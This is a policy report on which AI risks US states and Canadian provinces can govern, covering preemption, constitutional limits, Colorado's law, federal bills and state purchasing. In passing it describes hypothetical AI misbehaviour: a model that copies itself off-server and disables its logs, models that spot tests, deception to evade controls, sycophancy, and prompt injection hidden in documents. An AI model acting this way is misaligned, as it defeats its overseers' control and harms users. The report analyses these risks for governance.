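# Which AI risks states and provinces can govern with the powers they hold

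## The powers states hold and the AI risks in question

A federation divides lawmaking power between a national government and smaller governments with their own legislatures, such as those of the fifty US states and ten Canadian provinces. These smaller governments cannot sign treaties or control the export of computer chips, but they write the rules for car crashes, insurance, medical licences, building sites and public purchasing. Companies are now bringing artificial intelligence into all of these fields.

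Kohler (2025), in *Technology Federalism*, described US states as "regulators of first resort" for new technologies on which Congress has been slow to legislate, and saw this pattern most clearly in AI. The states together had one AI law in 2016 and more than 131 by 2024, according to Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating AI*. But much of what a state can do about AI needs no new statute. Below, a "lever" is any legal or financial power that a state or province can use to change what AI developers or users do. Both AI laws and court judgments against careless companies count as levers.

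### Where the powers come from

The broadest power of a US state is the "police power", which *Police Power* (Center for the Study of Federalism, 2006) defines as a state's inherent and general authority to make laws for the health, safety and welfare of its citizens. Congress must base each law on a power listed in the Constitution, such as the power over interstate commerce. A state legislature can act on a danger without a listed power, as long as it respects the Bill of Rights and other constitutional limits. In *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012), reproduced by Miller Politics, the Supreme Court gave punishing street crime, running public schools and zoning land as examples of how states use this power.

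Congress can regulate matters that fall within the states' police power. The Constitution Annotated (2022), in its chapter *Tenth Amendment*, describes how the Supreme Court reversed itself on this point. In 1918 the Court struck down a federal ban on interstate trade in goods made by child labour because it thought the ban invaded powers reserved to the states. In 1941 it overruled that decision and called the Tenth Amendment, which leaves undelegated powers to the states or the people, "but a truism". Congress can therefore regulate most commerce, presumably including most of the AI business, and can displace state law when it does so (preemption). States have had one firm protection since 1992, which is that Congress cannot order them to enact or enforce a federal regulatory programme.

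In Canada, the Constitution Act, 1867 (Government of Canada, *The Constitution Acts, 1867 to 1982*) gives Parliament power over trade and commerce, banking, patents, copyright and criminal law, among other things, and over whatever the Act does not assign to the provinces. The provinces have exclusive power over hospitals, municipal institutions, the administration of justice, and "Property and Civil Rights in the Province". *Property and Civil Rights* (Centre for Constitutional Studies, 2019) explains that this last phrase covers all of private law, meaning property, contracts, torts and trusts. Some commentators call it the "real residuary power" because it is so broad, even though the formal residuary power belongs to Parliament.

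AI is on neither list. Benoît Pelletier, a law professor and former Quebec minister, argued in Policy Options in 2023 that both levels of government can legislate on it, Ottawa through trade and criminal law and the provinces through property and civil rights or local matters. He argued that AI doesn't fall to Parliament by default as a new technology, because it involves older subjects that the constitution already divides between the two levels. A 2026 guide in the Global Legal Post gives the same division. Parliament has so far left much of its power over AI unused. Its proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act died after the prorogation of January 2025, and federal regulators now rely on existing privacy, human rights and consumer law, according to Chambers and Partners' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026).

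### The traditional state fields

Six areas of ordinary state government bear most directly on AI. Tort law, the law of civil wrongs, allows an injured person to sue whoever carelessly caused the injury, and state courts hear most of these cases. States license insurers, supervise the policies they sell, and can require insurance for risky activities, as nearly all states do for driving. State licensing boards decide who may practise medicine or law, and can revoke a licence. States also register vehicles, license drivers and set the rules of the road. They control land use, mostly by delegating the power to cities and counties, and so can influence where data centres are built. When states buy software for schools, prisons and benefit offices, they can write conditions into the contract.

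*States are the Stewards of the People's Trust in AI* (Sanders 2026) adds health care and education to the fields where states are the main regulators, and lists others that they share with the federal government, such as consumer protection and workplace safety. Twenty-two states are the primary regulators of occupational safety within their borders, and Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes that states administer, pays for about a fifth of national health spending. Sanders runs a nonprofit that promotes state action on AI safety and may have reason to list state powers generously, but a paper from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that wants states to hold back, also identifies land use, licensing and liability as state powers. The two papers differ on how states should use these powers. The Cato paper favours experiments under relaxed rules, such as Utah's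 pilot programme for new kinds of legal service, and questions whether governments short of technical staff could enforce much else.

States' traditional powers have also become politically important. In its *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the White House asked Congress to preempt burdensome state AI laws and bar states from regulating AI development, but proposed to spare general laws against fraud and consumer harm, zoning, and a state's own use of AI.

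Provinces hold closely similar powers in all these areas. Their power over property and civil rights covers torts and contracts, including insurance contracts, and hospitals and municipalities are listed separately as provincial responsibilities. Provinces also have exclusive power over sites for generating electricity, which matters to anyone who wants to build a data centre.

### Six risks

Researchers use "alignment" to mean getting an AI system to pursue what people intend. An alignment-relevant risk arises when a system pursues something other than what its developers, users or the public intend, or when people cannot tell whether it is doing so. State legislators also deal with job losses and copyright disputes, but these fall outside the definition.

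According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, a model's performance in tests before release does not reliably predict its behaviour afterwards, and it has become more common for models to distinguish a test from real use. Good behaviour in tests is therefore weaker evidence of how a model will behave after release than it looks.

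Responsibility for these risks can fall on the developer, which trains a model, or the deployer, which uses it in a product or service. A hospital that buys a diagnostic system is a deployer, and a company that runs its own chatbot is both. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) notes that Colorado enacted a law that put a duty of care on both developers and deployers. The Cato Institute paper raises the question of when an application built on somebody else's model becomes a separate product. Courts will have to answer that before they can decide who pays.

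AI systems that act in the physical world can cause accidents. For example, a self-driving forklift might mistake a crouching worker for a pallet and not brake. Ordinary software makes mistakes too, but when a system acts on its own, people have less time to step in before a mistake does damage.

AI systems can also harm users by manipulating or flattering them. *A companion chatbot agrees with a lonely man that his doctor is lying to him, and he stops taking his heart medicine.* Researchers call the flattering behaviour sycophancy, which means giving answers that fit the user's stated preferences at the expense of the facts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which researchers tuned language models to sound warm. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice.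 Their scores on standard benchmarks stayed similar to those of more reliable models, so a regulator who checked only those scores would have missed the problem.

Unsafe delegation of expert judgement involves a human failing as well as a technical one. For example, a radiologist at the end of a long shift might approve software's reading of a scan without opening the image. Psychologists call this tendency to trust a machine's output without enough scrutiny "automation bias". It can do harm when the output is wrong. A study of more than 300,000 real interactions in a medical setting, which the same survey cites, found that models with strong test results still produced clinically unsafe or ambiguous answers.

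Misuse for biological or cyber attacks differs in that the user gets what he wants from the AI. For example, an extortionist who cannot program could have an AI agent break into a county hospital's computers and lock its records. This still fits the definition because neither the developer nor the public intended the model to be used that way. Several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 after they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) names Anthropic's Claude Mythos as an example of a system that needs continuous study, because models with its hacking skills could power agents that carry out cyber attacks without human help.

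Loss of control during internal deployment is the risk furthest from a state's daily business. Internal deployment is the use of a model inside the company that made it, before or without public release. For example, a model running experiments for the company might copy itself to servers outside the experiment and switch off the logs that would have shown this. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) predicts that companies will use the most advanced future systems internally first. Companies often give the internal version fewer safeguards and wider permissions, as Kwon and Casper (2026) explain in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*. That version may comply with any request, write experimental code and start training runs, none of which a customer's chatbot can do.

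Definitions of loss of control vary, which affects what a state could hope to govern. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) uses a narrow one, in which regaining control is "extremely costly or impossible", because it is concerned with catastrophes. This report uses the term more widely, to mean that a system acts against its operators' instructions and they cannot promptly detect, stop or reverse what it does. This includes smaller incidents, which a reporting rule or an inspection might catch before a large one occurs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which covers evidence up to December 2025, judged that systems of that time lacked the capabilities for the extreme scenario. By August 2026, the *Singapore Consensus* was describing research on how often and why AI systems behave in ways that undermine human control.

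Competitive haste is the last of the six risks, and it makes each of the others more likely. *A company two months behind its rival lets its model redesign its own training over a weekend, and cuts the review of the result from three weeks to three days.* A developer that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to one that does not. The extreme form is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors with little or no human input. Companies have been deliberately moving in that direction. Kwon and Casper quote Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that Claude plays a "very active role in designing the next Claude", and report that Sam Altman of OpenAI set March 2028 as the target for a true automated AI researcher.

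### Four questions to ask of a lever

A state's legal power can be broad and still fail to address a particular AI risk. The four questions below are this report's own way of comparing powers, and don't come from any statute or published framework.

However serious a danger is, each of these powers applies only once a particular event occurs. A tort suit requires an injury, a licensing decision requires an application, and a purchasing rule requires a contract.

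A rule for hospitals changes the decisions of the hospitals that deploy an AI system, but it changes the developer's decisions only if enough hospitals start demanding a different product.

Some state powers, such as requiring permits, apply before harm occurs, while others, such as awarding damages, apply afterward. The distinction isn't absolute, because the prospect of paying damages can make a company careful in advance. Timing matters most for harms that nobody can undo, because compensation is a poor substitute for preventing them. But acting early is also risky, because evidence about new AI risks comes slowly and rules made without it may turn out useless or harmful. Migineishvili and colleagues also report the criticism that rules meant to anticipate harm can miss the harms that are hardest to measure.

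A state's ability to recognize AI risks depends partly on its expertise. Of the 31 states that had set up committees to study AI, 18 had published reports, and Migineishvili and colleagues found that these reports treated risks briefly and without much detail. The state also needs access to information, since even a well-staffed agency cannot act on a risk it has no means of learning about.

This example involves all four. Suppose a delivery robot runs on the sidewalks of a mid-sized city, and an AI company somewhere uses an unreleased model to write and test its own training code.

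| Question | Delivery robot | Unreleased model |
|---|---|---|
| What event brings a lever into play? | A permit application, a contract or a collision | No sale, permit or injury; only a rule written for internal use would apply |
| Whose decision changes? | The delivery company's, and perhaps the manufacturer's | The developer's |
| Before or after the harm? | Permit conditions before, damages after | Mostly after, once the harm has left the building |
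| Can the state see? | Yes, through witnesses, police reports and insurance claims | Only what the company or an employee discloses |

Location explains part of the contrast. The robot, the sidewalk and the woman it knocks over are all in one state, whose courts and road rules apply. The model's engineers may work in California while its servers are in Texas, and a failure could hurt people anywhere. California has more direct authority over such a developer than most states do, because many of the leading AI companies are based there. A state with neither the offices nor the servers has to wait until the model is used there or causes harm there.

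Even California would have trouble governing internal use, the last row of the table. Regulators can learn about a product on the market without its maker's cooperation, because users complain and researchers and competitors take it apart. Kwon and Casper point out that internal use produces no such evidence. They add that a regulator can then be stuck, needing certain facts to show that a rule covers a company but unable to demand them until it has shown that the rule applies. American nuclear plants, by comparison, have federal inspectors on site with live access to monitoring data. California's and New York's frontier-AI statutes do address internal use, but through summaries that the developers themselves write.

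If the AI company later licenses its model to the robot maker, the state gains every power in the robot's column, but only over the robot. The version still used in the laboratory may have different permissions and fewer safeguards, so the state would learn little about that version from the robot's clean record on the sidewalk.

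## Federal and constitutional limits on state AI law

State AI laws, whether they allow inspection of unreleased models or only set rules for chatbots, must comply with federal law and the Constitution. Congress has not passed a general AI statute, so for now the limits on states come mostly from older constitutional doctrines, which AI companies and the Justice Department have started to use in court.

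### Preemption

The Constitution makes federal law supreme over state law. In express preemption, Congress writes into a statute that states may not regulate some subject, and courts decide whether a state's law falls within that wording. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which shields websites from liability for what their users post, has such a clause overriding inconsistent state law. In April 2025, X Corp., the social media company that Elon Musk's AI company xAI had bought a month earlier, relied on section 230 when it sued Minnesota over the state's ban on election deepfakes. A court would have to decide whether the ban would hold X liable as the publisher of somebody else's video. Courts have not settled whether section 230 also protects a company whose own chatbot produced the harmful text.

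Under conflict preemption, a federal law can override a state law without a clause saying so. A court asks whether a company can obey both laws at once and, if it can, whether the state law still obstructs what Congress was trying to achieve. Suppose Congress enacted the Great American AI Act, a draft bill from June 2026, without its clause on state laws. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the draft would give developers 15 days to report most serious safety incidents to a federal office, while New York and Illinois allow 72 hours. A company could obey both by reporting within 72 hours. To challenge the state deadlines, it would therefore have to argue that Congress chose 15 days to give engineers time to find out what went wrong, and that hurried state reports defeat that purpose.

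The Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in *Geier v. American Honda* (2000). A federal rule had let carmakers introduce airbags gradually, and an injured driver's lawsuit would in effect have required them at once. The Court rejected such an argument in *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009) because it found no sign that Congress meant federal approval of a drug label to stop state law from requiring stronger warnings. The outcome depends heavily on what Congress wrote about its purpose.

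A president cannot preempt state law by executive order without a supporting statute, and a federal agency can preempt it only within the authority that Congress gave the agency.

### Laws that reach across state lines

Courts also read the Constitution's grant of power over interstate commerce as a limit on the states, even where Congress has passed no law. Under this "dormant Commerce Clause", a state may not discriminate against interstate trade or burden it unduly. (A state that is buying something for itself has more freedom.)

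*National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) made the doctrine harder to use. California had banned the sale of pork from pigs whose mothers were kept in very small pens, wherever the farm was. Nearly all the pork Californians eat comes from other states. The producers conceded that the law treated Californian and outside farms alike, but argued that it was invalid because in practice it controlled farming elsewhere. The Supreme Court declined to adopt a general rule against state laws with that effect. The producers also lost on an older balancing test, under which a court strikes down a law whose burden on interstate trade clearly exceeds its local benefits. The justices disagreed about why the producers lost on that test, and six of them left it in place.

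Illinois's SB 315, which requires outside audits of large frontier developers, would probably survive this analysis. It doesn't favour Illinois companies, and after the pork case, its effect on engineers in California isn't enough to strike it down. A developer would have to show that an annual audit burdens interstate trade as a whole, and that the burden clearly exceeds the benefit to people in Illinois of catching a dangerous model, which is hard to show.

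Illinois would have a weaker case for governing a model that a Californian company used only in its own offices. The Court distinguished California's pork law, which applied to sales in California, from laws that directly regulate dealings with no connection to the state that passed them.

### Compelled disclosure

Many AI laws require companies to publish information, and the First Amendment limits a government's power to compel speech. Under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), a state may require a business to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about what it sells. The requirement must reasonably relate to a legitimate interest, such as preventing deception, and must not be unduly burdensome. Other compelled speech faces stricter tests. Few laws pass the strictest, which requires the state to prove that its law is narrowly tailored to a compelling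 interest.

California's AB 2013 requires developers of any size to post high-level summaries of their training data, as the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* on the draft Act explains. xAI sued to block the law in December 2025, arguing that it compelled speech and took the company's trade secrets without payment. A list of data sources is factual, but it is less clearly uncontroversial when authors and artists are suing over the same data. A court must also consider whether the summaries help consumers enough to justify requiring them. In March 2026, a federal judge declined to suspend the law while the case continued.

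Laws that make a company assess its own dangers are more vulnerable to First Amendment challenges. In 2024 the federal appeals court for the western states held that two California laws probably violated the First Amendment. One made social media companies report how they defined and handled hate speech and disinformation, and the other made online businesses assess in writing how their products might harm children. The court ruled against the second law even though businesses had to give the assessments only to the state, and only on request. A statute that requires a developer to report its test results and safety procedures, as California's SB 53 largely does, is easier to defend than one that requires the developer's opinion on how likely its model is to cause a disaster.

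### The federal campaign against state AI laws

Republicans in Congress first tried to block most state AI laws through their 2025 budget bill. It included a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state laws that restricted or regulated AI models, AI systems or automated decisions, with an exception for laws that made AI easier to build or use. The moratorium's backers offered to shorten it to five years, but in July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove it from the bill.

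The vote makes the opposition look broader than it was. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, attributed the defeat to how senators had to write the proposal to fit budget-bill rules, and noted that Senator Ted Cruz had already pledged to bring it back. By November, Republican lawmakers were circulating preemption language again, as Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*.

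President Trump then acted without Congress, issuing an executive order on 11 December 2025 that directed the Attorney General to create an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also directed the Commerce Department to identify burdensome state laws and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states that had them. The Justice Department set up the task force in January 2026. The order could not itself preempt state laws, so the task force had to rely on existing statutes and the Constitution. Colorado's AI Act was the only state law the order singled out for criticism.

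### Colorado replaces its AI Act

Colorado passed its AI Act, SB 24-205, in May 2024. It imposed a duty of care on developers and deployers to protect people from discrimination, including unintentional discrimination, in important decisions such as hiring and lending. Governor Jared Polis signed it with reservations, and in 2025 the legislature postponed its start from February to June 2026.

In April 2026 xAI sued, arguing among other things that the Act would force it to change its model's outputs. The Justice Department intervened later that month, arguing that the Act violated equal protection. The Act exempted the use of AI to increase diversity or redress past discrimination, and the department argued that Colorado was therefore requiring some discrimination and allowing other kinds.

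The legislature replaced the Act before a court ruled on any of this. LawFuel's *Colorado's AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado's AI Act* (2026) dates the repeal and replacement to 14 May. The old law never came into operation, and the new one, SB 26-189, is narrower and takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Zweifel-Keegan, *A view from DC*, 2026).

Colorado's SB 26-189 covers technology that processes personal data to make, guide or assist decisions about people in areas such as jobs, housing, credit, insurance and health care. *科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見 聚焦自動化決策技術責任* (葉, 2026) sets out its main terms. Developers must tell deployers what a system is for, what its known limits are and what kinds of data trained it. Deployers must notify people before using the system on them. After an adverse decision, deployers have 30 days to explain the result and the technology's part in it, and to tell the person how to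 ask for "meaningful human review". The state attorney general enforces the law, and individuals cannot sue under it. Until 2030, a company gets 60 days to fix a violation unless it was deliberate or repeated.

The review requirement addresses automation bias directly if the reviewer does more than approve the software's answer again. But it applies only after an adverse decision, so a patient whom the software wrongly clears has nothing to appeal.

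The attorney general's office published draft rules in August and a revised draft on 6 October, then held a hearing on 26 October. Business groups asked for more time, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce wanted at least twelve months after the final rules (Crenshaw 2026, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*). The office offered instead to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjusted. Crenshaw objected that such a statement doesn't bind later enforcement decisions. His objection is reasonable, since Attorney General Phil Weiser's final term ends in January 2027, the month the law takes effect.

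As of early December 2026, Colorado is enforcing neither its old AI Act nor the new one. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) described enforcement as suspended because of xAI's suit, but the suit challenged the old Act, and in October the state was still preparing to enforce the new one starting in January.

### What Congress might take from the states

The White House published its framework for Congress in March 2026. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts) released their draft of the Great American AI Act. They introduced a reworked version in July as the FRONTIER Act. The three proposals divide power as follows.

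| Subject | White House framework, March | Great American AI Act draft, June | FRONTIER Act, July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developing models | States lose it | States lose laws that specifically regulate it | States lose disclosure, audit and incident-reporting rules on catastrophic risk |
| Using AI | States may not unduly burden uses that are lawful without AI | States keep it | States keep it, if developers get no duties over development, training, evaluation or release |
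| Penalising developers for misuse by others | States lose it | States keep common-law claims, including product liability | No separate provision |
| General laws | States keep them | States keep them | States keep those that do not target AI developers |
| Protecting children | States keep general laws | States keep general laws and rules on deployed products | States keep AI-specific laws too |
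| The state's own purchasing and use | States keep it | States keep it, as a rule on use | States keep it |
| Land use for data centres | States keep it | States keep it, as general law | States keep it, as general law |
| New federal duties | No new AI regulator | Safety plans, incident reports, outside audits, whistleblower protection | Safety plans, incident reports, outside audits, emergency orders |
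| Expiry of preemption | None | Three years | None |

The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan described the June draft as "federalizing" the frontier-safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, and as preempting California's AB 2013 and part of the state's law on marking AI-generated content. Federalizing a law would have much the same effect on a state as preempting it, because the state could no longer enforce its own version, although its attorney general could sue under the federal one.

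The federal version also differed in substance. State laws count it as a reportable incident when a model deceives its developer to evade controls, which is one of the most useful events a company could report for anyone worried about loss of control. The June draft left this out, as the Future of Privacy Forum pointed out, though it was broader in not requiring that anyone had been harmed. A state that had given up its own rule could not have restored this requirement. The sponsors put deception back in the FRONTIER Act, for cases outside a planned test where it shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

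### Developing a model or deploying it

The June draft would have preempted state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, as quoted in eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*, but let states regulate what happens on or after deployment. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *How the Great American AI Act Harms Workers, Children, and Civil Rights* (2026) concedes that the split is intuitive, but argues that it fails because all the core safety work happens during development. A state could act against a company whose chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, but might not be able to require the change in training that would fix the problem.

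Lawyers also disagree about which state laws the draft would override. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a research group, read it as overriding a Texas ban on developing AI systems intended to produce child sexual abuse material. Out of Control's *A Missing Word Makes a Big Difference* replied that the draft covers the development of AI models, while the Texas law covers systems, the products built around them. On that reading, much of what state laws call development would count as deployment under the draft, and states could still regulate it.

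For most products, the definition of deployment matters only in borderline cases. A delivery robot on the sidewalk is deployed under any definition. The wording matters most for a model that a company uses only inside its own laboratory. If deployment means release to customers, the model has not been deployed and the state has no authority over it, but if deployment includes any use, employees deploy the model when they give it work. The question is harder when that work is writing training code for the next model, because the company is then using one model and developing another at the same time. Under the broad reading of "development", a state would lose authority over the activity most likely to lead to recursive self-improvement.

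The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as published by the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, avoids some of this difficulty. It defines "developer" to include a company that builds a model for internal use, so keeping a model in-house would not exempt it. The Act also preempts state law by subject instead of by stage. States could not impose new duties on developers to disclose how they manage catastrophic risk, have that management audited, or report safety incidents. A state rule about conduct, such as requiring two employees to approve before a model gets permission to change its own monitoring, does not obviously fall into any of these categories. But the state would have lost its own means of checking compliance and would depend on the federal reports that its attorney general could opt in to receive.

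Conflict preemption could still block such a rule. The Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a developer's internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, for up to 45 days at first and then for renewable periods of 90 days. This would be the only way for federal officials to do so, and the Act doesn't mention state officials. A company ordered by a state to shut down a model would surely argue that Congress had given that decision to the Secretary.

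### "Generally applicable" laws

All three proposals exempt generally applicable laws in some form, so their effect depends heavily on which laws count as generally applicable. Bullock (2025), in *AI Preemption and "Generally Applicable" Laws*, found that experts agree on very little beyond the basic idea that such a law does not single out AI. SB 53 fails that test because it places duties specifically on AI companies.

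Some laws are harder to classify. Tennessee's ELVIS Act bans copying an artist's voice without permission by any technology, but the legislature passed it in 2024 because AI had become good at copying voices. A court would call the act general based on its text, but might not based on its purpose. Bullock also raises the case of an old law that wasn't written with AI in mind but burdens AI more than other technology. He found no court decisions that settle these questions, and expects years of litigation in which courts disagree.

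Negligence law is very general, and the June draft expressly protected common-law claims, but the FRONTIER Act's list of exceptions does not name them. This could matter because the Act displaces state "requirements", and the Supreme Court, in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), treated duties under state tort law as "requirements" that a federal statute could preempt. Suppose a jury found a developer negligent for failing to warn the public about a dangerous test result. The developer could argue that the verdict had created a new disclosure duty. The injured person would answer that the duty to warn applies to every manufacturer, and would probably have the stronger argument, but adding a line to the bill that protects common-law claims would avoid the dispute.

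### One national standard or many

Supporters of preemption argue that one set of rules should apply to AI models because developers offer the same model in every state. In *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte, 2026), Representative Erin Houchin warned that "a patchwork of fifty different state laws" could cause the country to fall behind China. The American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* reports the milder claim that consistent standards support innovation and reduce fragmentation. State laws do differ, but the differences are easy to exaggerate for the most powerful models, because the California, New York and Illinois laws share most of their requirements.

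The stronger argument for a federal role is that the federal government has more capacity than the states. The June draft would have authorised $100 million a year for the federal AI testing centre, up from $15 million now, and let it pay technical experts more than normal government salaries. Few states could match that funding or pay. A federal agency can also follow a company whose offices, servers and customers are in different states. No state has a power comparable to the proposed one to halt a model's internal use nationwide.

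One argument for state AI laws is that Congress has considered many AI bills and enacted few, while several states have working statutes that the federal drafters copied. Another is that state law can still protect the public if a federal agency is weak or unwilling to act. Trahan's office made a version of this argument for letting state attorneys general enforce the federal rules, so that the federal government "isn't a single point of failure". Under that arrangement, though, attorneys general could enforce only the rules Congress wrote, while a state legislature can write new ones when existing rules miss something, which is likely because AI changes so fast.

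These positions are compatible if Congress sets a minimum and lets states go further, as it has done in much of environmental law. Bullock (2026) comes close to this view in *Congress Should Do Something*, which called the June draft the best federal frontier-safety framework yet proposed but judged it harmful on balance because it would preempt so much state law. The sponsors narrowed the preemption over the next seven weeks. Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomed the change in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, but objected to the remaining preemption and the lack of a whistleblower channel. Some conservatives object to any preemption. Representative Chip Roy of Texas called it a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

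### After the November 2026 elections

Democrats will hold both chambers of Congress from January, as Smith (2026) writes in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*. That makes another broad moratorium unlikely. But Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, notes that any bill must survive the veto of a president who wants light regulation, and hopes this will produce a modest compromise. Such a compromise would probably include some preemption, because the White House has asked for it.

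The FRONTIER Act went to two House committees on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). It will lapse when this Congress ends in January unless it passes first. Trahan evidently plans to continue, because the Targeted News Service reported that she released a summary of an updated version on 19 November, with the full text to follow. Until Congress passes a law, states can enforce their AI laws unless a court blocks them. The executive order and the task force remain in place, so a state that passes an ambitious law should still budget for a lawsuit.

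### Canada and Australia

When courts review a Canadian province's law, they ask what the law is mainly about and whether the constitution gives that subject to the provinces, a question American states do not face. A province could therefore regulate a hospital's use of diagnostic software, but it could not create a new crime of AI-assisted fraud, because criminal law belongs to Parliament.

The division of powers also limits Parliament. In 2011 the Supreme Court of Canada advised that a proposed national securities law exceeded Parliament's powers because it would have taken over the everyday regulation of contracts and property, which belongs to the provinces. A detailed federal code for AI products might meet the same objection. In 2021 the Court upheld minimum national standards for carbon pricing as a matter of national concern, partly because one province's failure to act would harm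 the others. That reasoning would support a federal law on loss of control of the most powerful models much better than one on misleading chatbots.

When valid federal and provincial laws overlap, the federal law prevails only if the two conflict or the provincial law frustrates the federal purpose. Canadian courts are reluctant to infer that Parliament meant to exclude the provinces from a whole field. However, a province has less power beyond its borders, because its main powers cover matters "in the Province". Ontario, for example, would struggle to regulate a laboratory in British Columbia whose model nobody in Ontario uses.

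Australia's states, like American ones, hold general lawmaking power, but Australian courts more readily find that federal law overrides state law than Canadian courts find that it overrides provincial law. Since the 1920s, the High Court has held that a state law can be invalid if the federal parliament meant its own statute to be the complete law on the subject, even when people could obey both laws. A federal AI statute could therefore override an AI law in New South Wales when a similar Canadian statute would leave the same law in force in Ontario.

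## State purchasing of AI

A state has more freedom when buying AI than when regulating it. Like any customer, it can turn down a product it considers unsafe, and the federal proposals would not restrict a state's own purchasing. The Federation of American Scientists' *How State Should Purchase AI to Ensure Accountable Use* (2026) calls purchasing the first line of defence for responsible AI in the public sector. How well it works depends on what officials write into the contract and whether anyone later checks that the terms are met.

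### A purchase from start to finish

Suppose a state labour department wants an AI agent to sort unemployment claims, request missing documents and recommend whether to pay.

Officials begin by specifying what they want to buy. They could let the agent read claims but require an employee's approval before it changes a payment record, and require it to stop at once when an employee cancels a task. Bidders would have to show that their agents meet both requirements on old claims, including some with instructions to the agent hidden in the uploaded documents. The department has the most bargaining power at this stage because the bidders are still competing.

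Next, vendors make written statements about their products. The State of California's *GenAI Reporting and Factsheet* (2025), in the version posted by the state prison system, requires bidders to describe any generative AI that materially affects a state system, the risk to the state or the performance of the contract. Leaving out information can disqualify the bidder or void the contract. The older statewide form, the California Department of General Services' *Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) Reporting and Factsheet* (2024), covered any use of generative AI. Under the newer wording, the vendor makes the first judgment about which uses are material. California could also use either form to request safety test results and a list of known failures.

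The department then assesses the risk. In California, the agency's chief information officer does this once a vendor has disclosed possible AI use, according to the California Department of General Services' *2025 Summary of GenAI Changes* (2025). A good assessment covers the people who work with the system as well as the model. An employee who would catch many of the agent's mistakes with ten minutes to review each recommendation will probably approve whatever it recommends if she has only forty seconds, and a mistake she misses could cause someone to miss a rent payment.

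California's standard contract terms have included AI clauses since February 2025. For the claims agent, the most useful clause would require the vendor to give notice before replacing the underlying model, because a new model can behave differently on the same claims. Other clauses could require the vendor to report within 72 hours whenever the agent exceeds its permissions, and to give the state the complete logs.

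Once the agent is running, the department has to monitor it. Employees could decide a random sample of claims without seeing the agent's recommendation. The department could then compare their decisions with those on similar claims where employees did see it. This would show how often the agent is wrong and how often people defer to it anyway.

Finally, the department needs a practical way to end the contract. Government contracts commonly let the agency terminate without proving a breach. To use that right, the department must be able to recover its data in a usable form and have enough trained staff to process claims while it finds a replacement.

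### California's Executive Order N-5-26

In March 2024, California published its first guidelines for buying generative AI, the California Department of Technology's *GenAI Guidelines* (2024), written for purchasing staff, lawyers and information officers. Governor Gavin Newsom issued the State of California's *Executive Order N-5-26* (2026) on 30 March 2026. It gave the Department of General Services and the Department of Technology 120 days, until 28 July, to recommend new certifications for companies that want to do business with the state.

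Vendors would "attest to and explain their policies and safeguards" for protecting public safety and preventing misuse of their technology. The order lists three subjects:

- illegal content, such as child sexual abuse material and intimate images shared without consent;
- models that display harmful bias, or that lack governance to reduce it;
- violations of civil rights and liberties, including free speech, voting, "human autonomy" and protection from unlawful discrimination, detention and surveillance.

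The Governor of California's *As Trump rolls back protections, Governor Newsom signs first-of-its-kind executive order* (2026) promised to "raise the bar" for AI companies through an order on state purchasing. Two law firms that advise those companies describe the order as limited. Ropes & Gray's *Newsom Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Vendor Certification and Procurement Framework* (2026) calls it "legally modest" because it directs departments to submit recommendations. Akin's *Executive Order N-5-26* (2026) adds that it lacks the force of law and doesn't tell agencies to re-examine existing contracts. The certifications that departments recommend "may be incorporated" into state contracting, but the order doesn't require this.

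The order also directs the state's chief information security officer to review new federal designations of companies as supply-chain risks. If the officer finds a designation improper, the two departments must issue guidance so that state agencies can easily keep buying from the company. Alston & Bird connects this provision to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, which had sought assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. A federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic in September 2026 (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, 2026). A designated company could still sell to California, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *California Issues Executive Order on Procurement* (2026), though someone might challenge the arrangement in court. The review could help a developer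 keep state business after it loses federal business by refusing dangerous uses, but it does not assess whether the company's models are safe.

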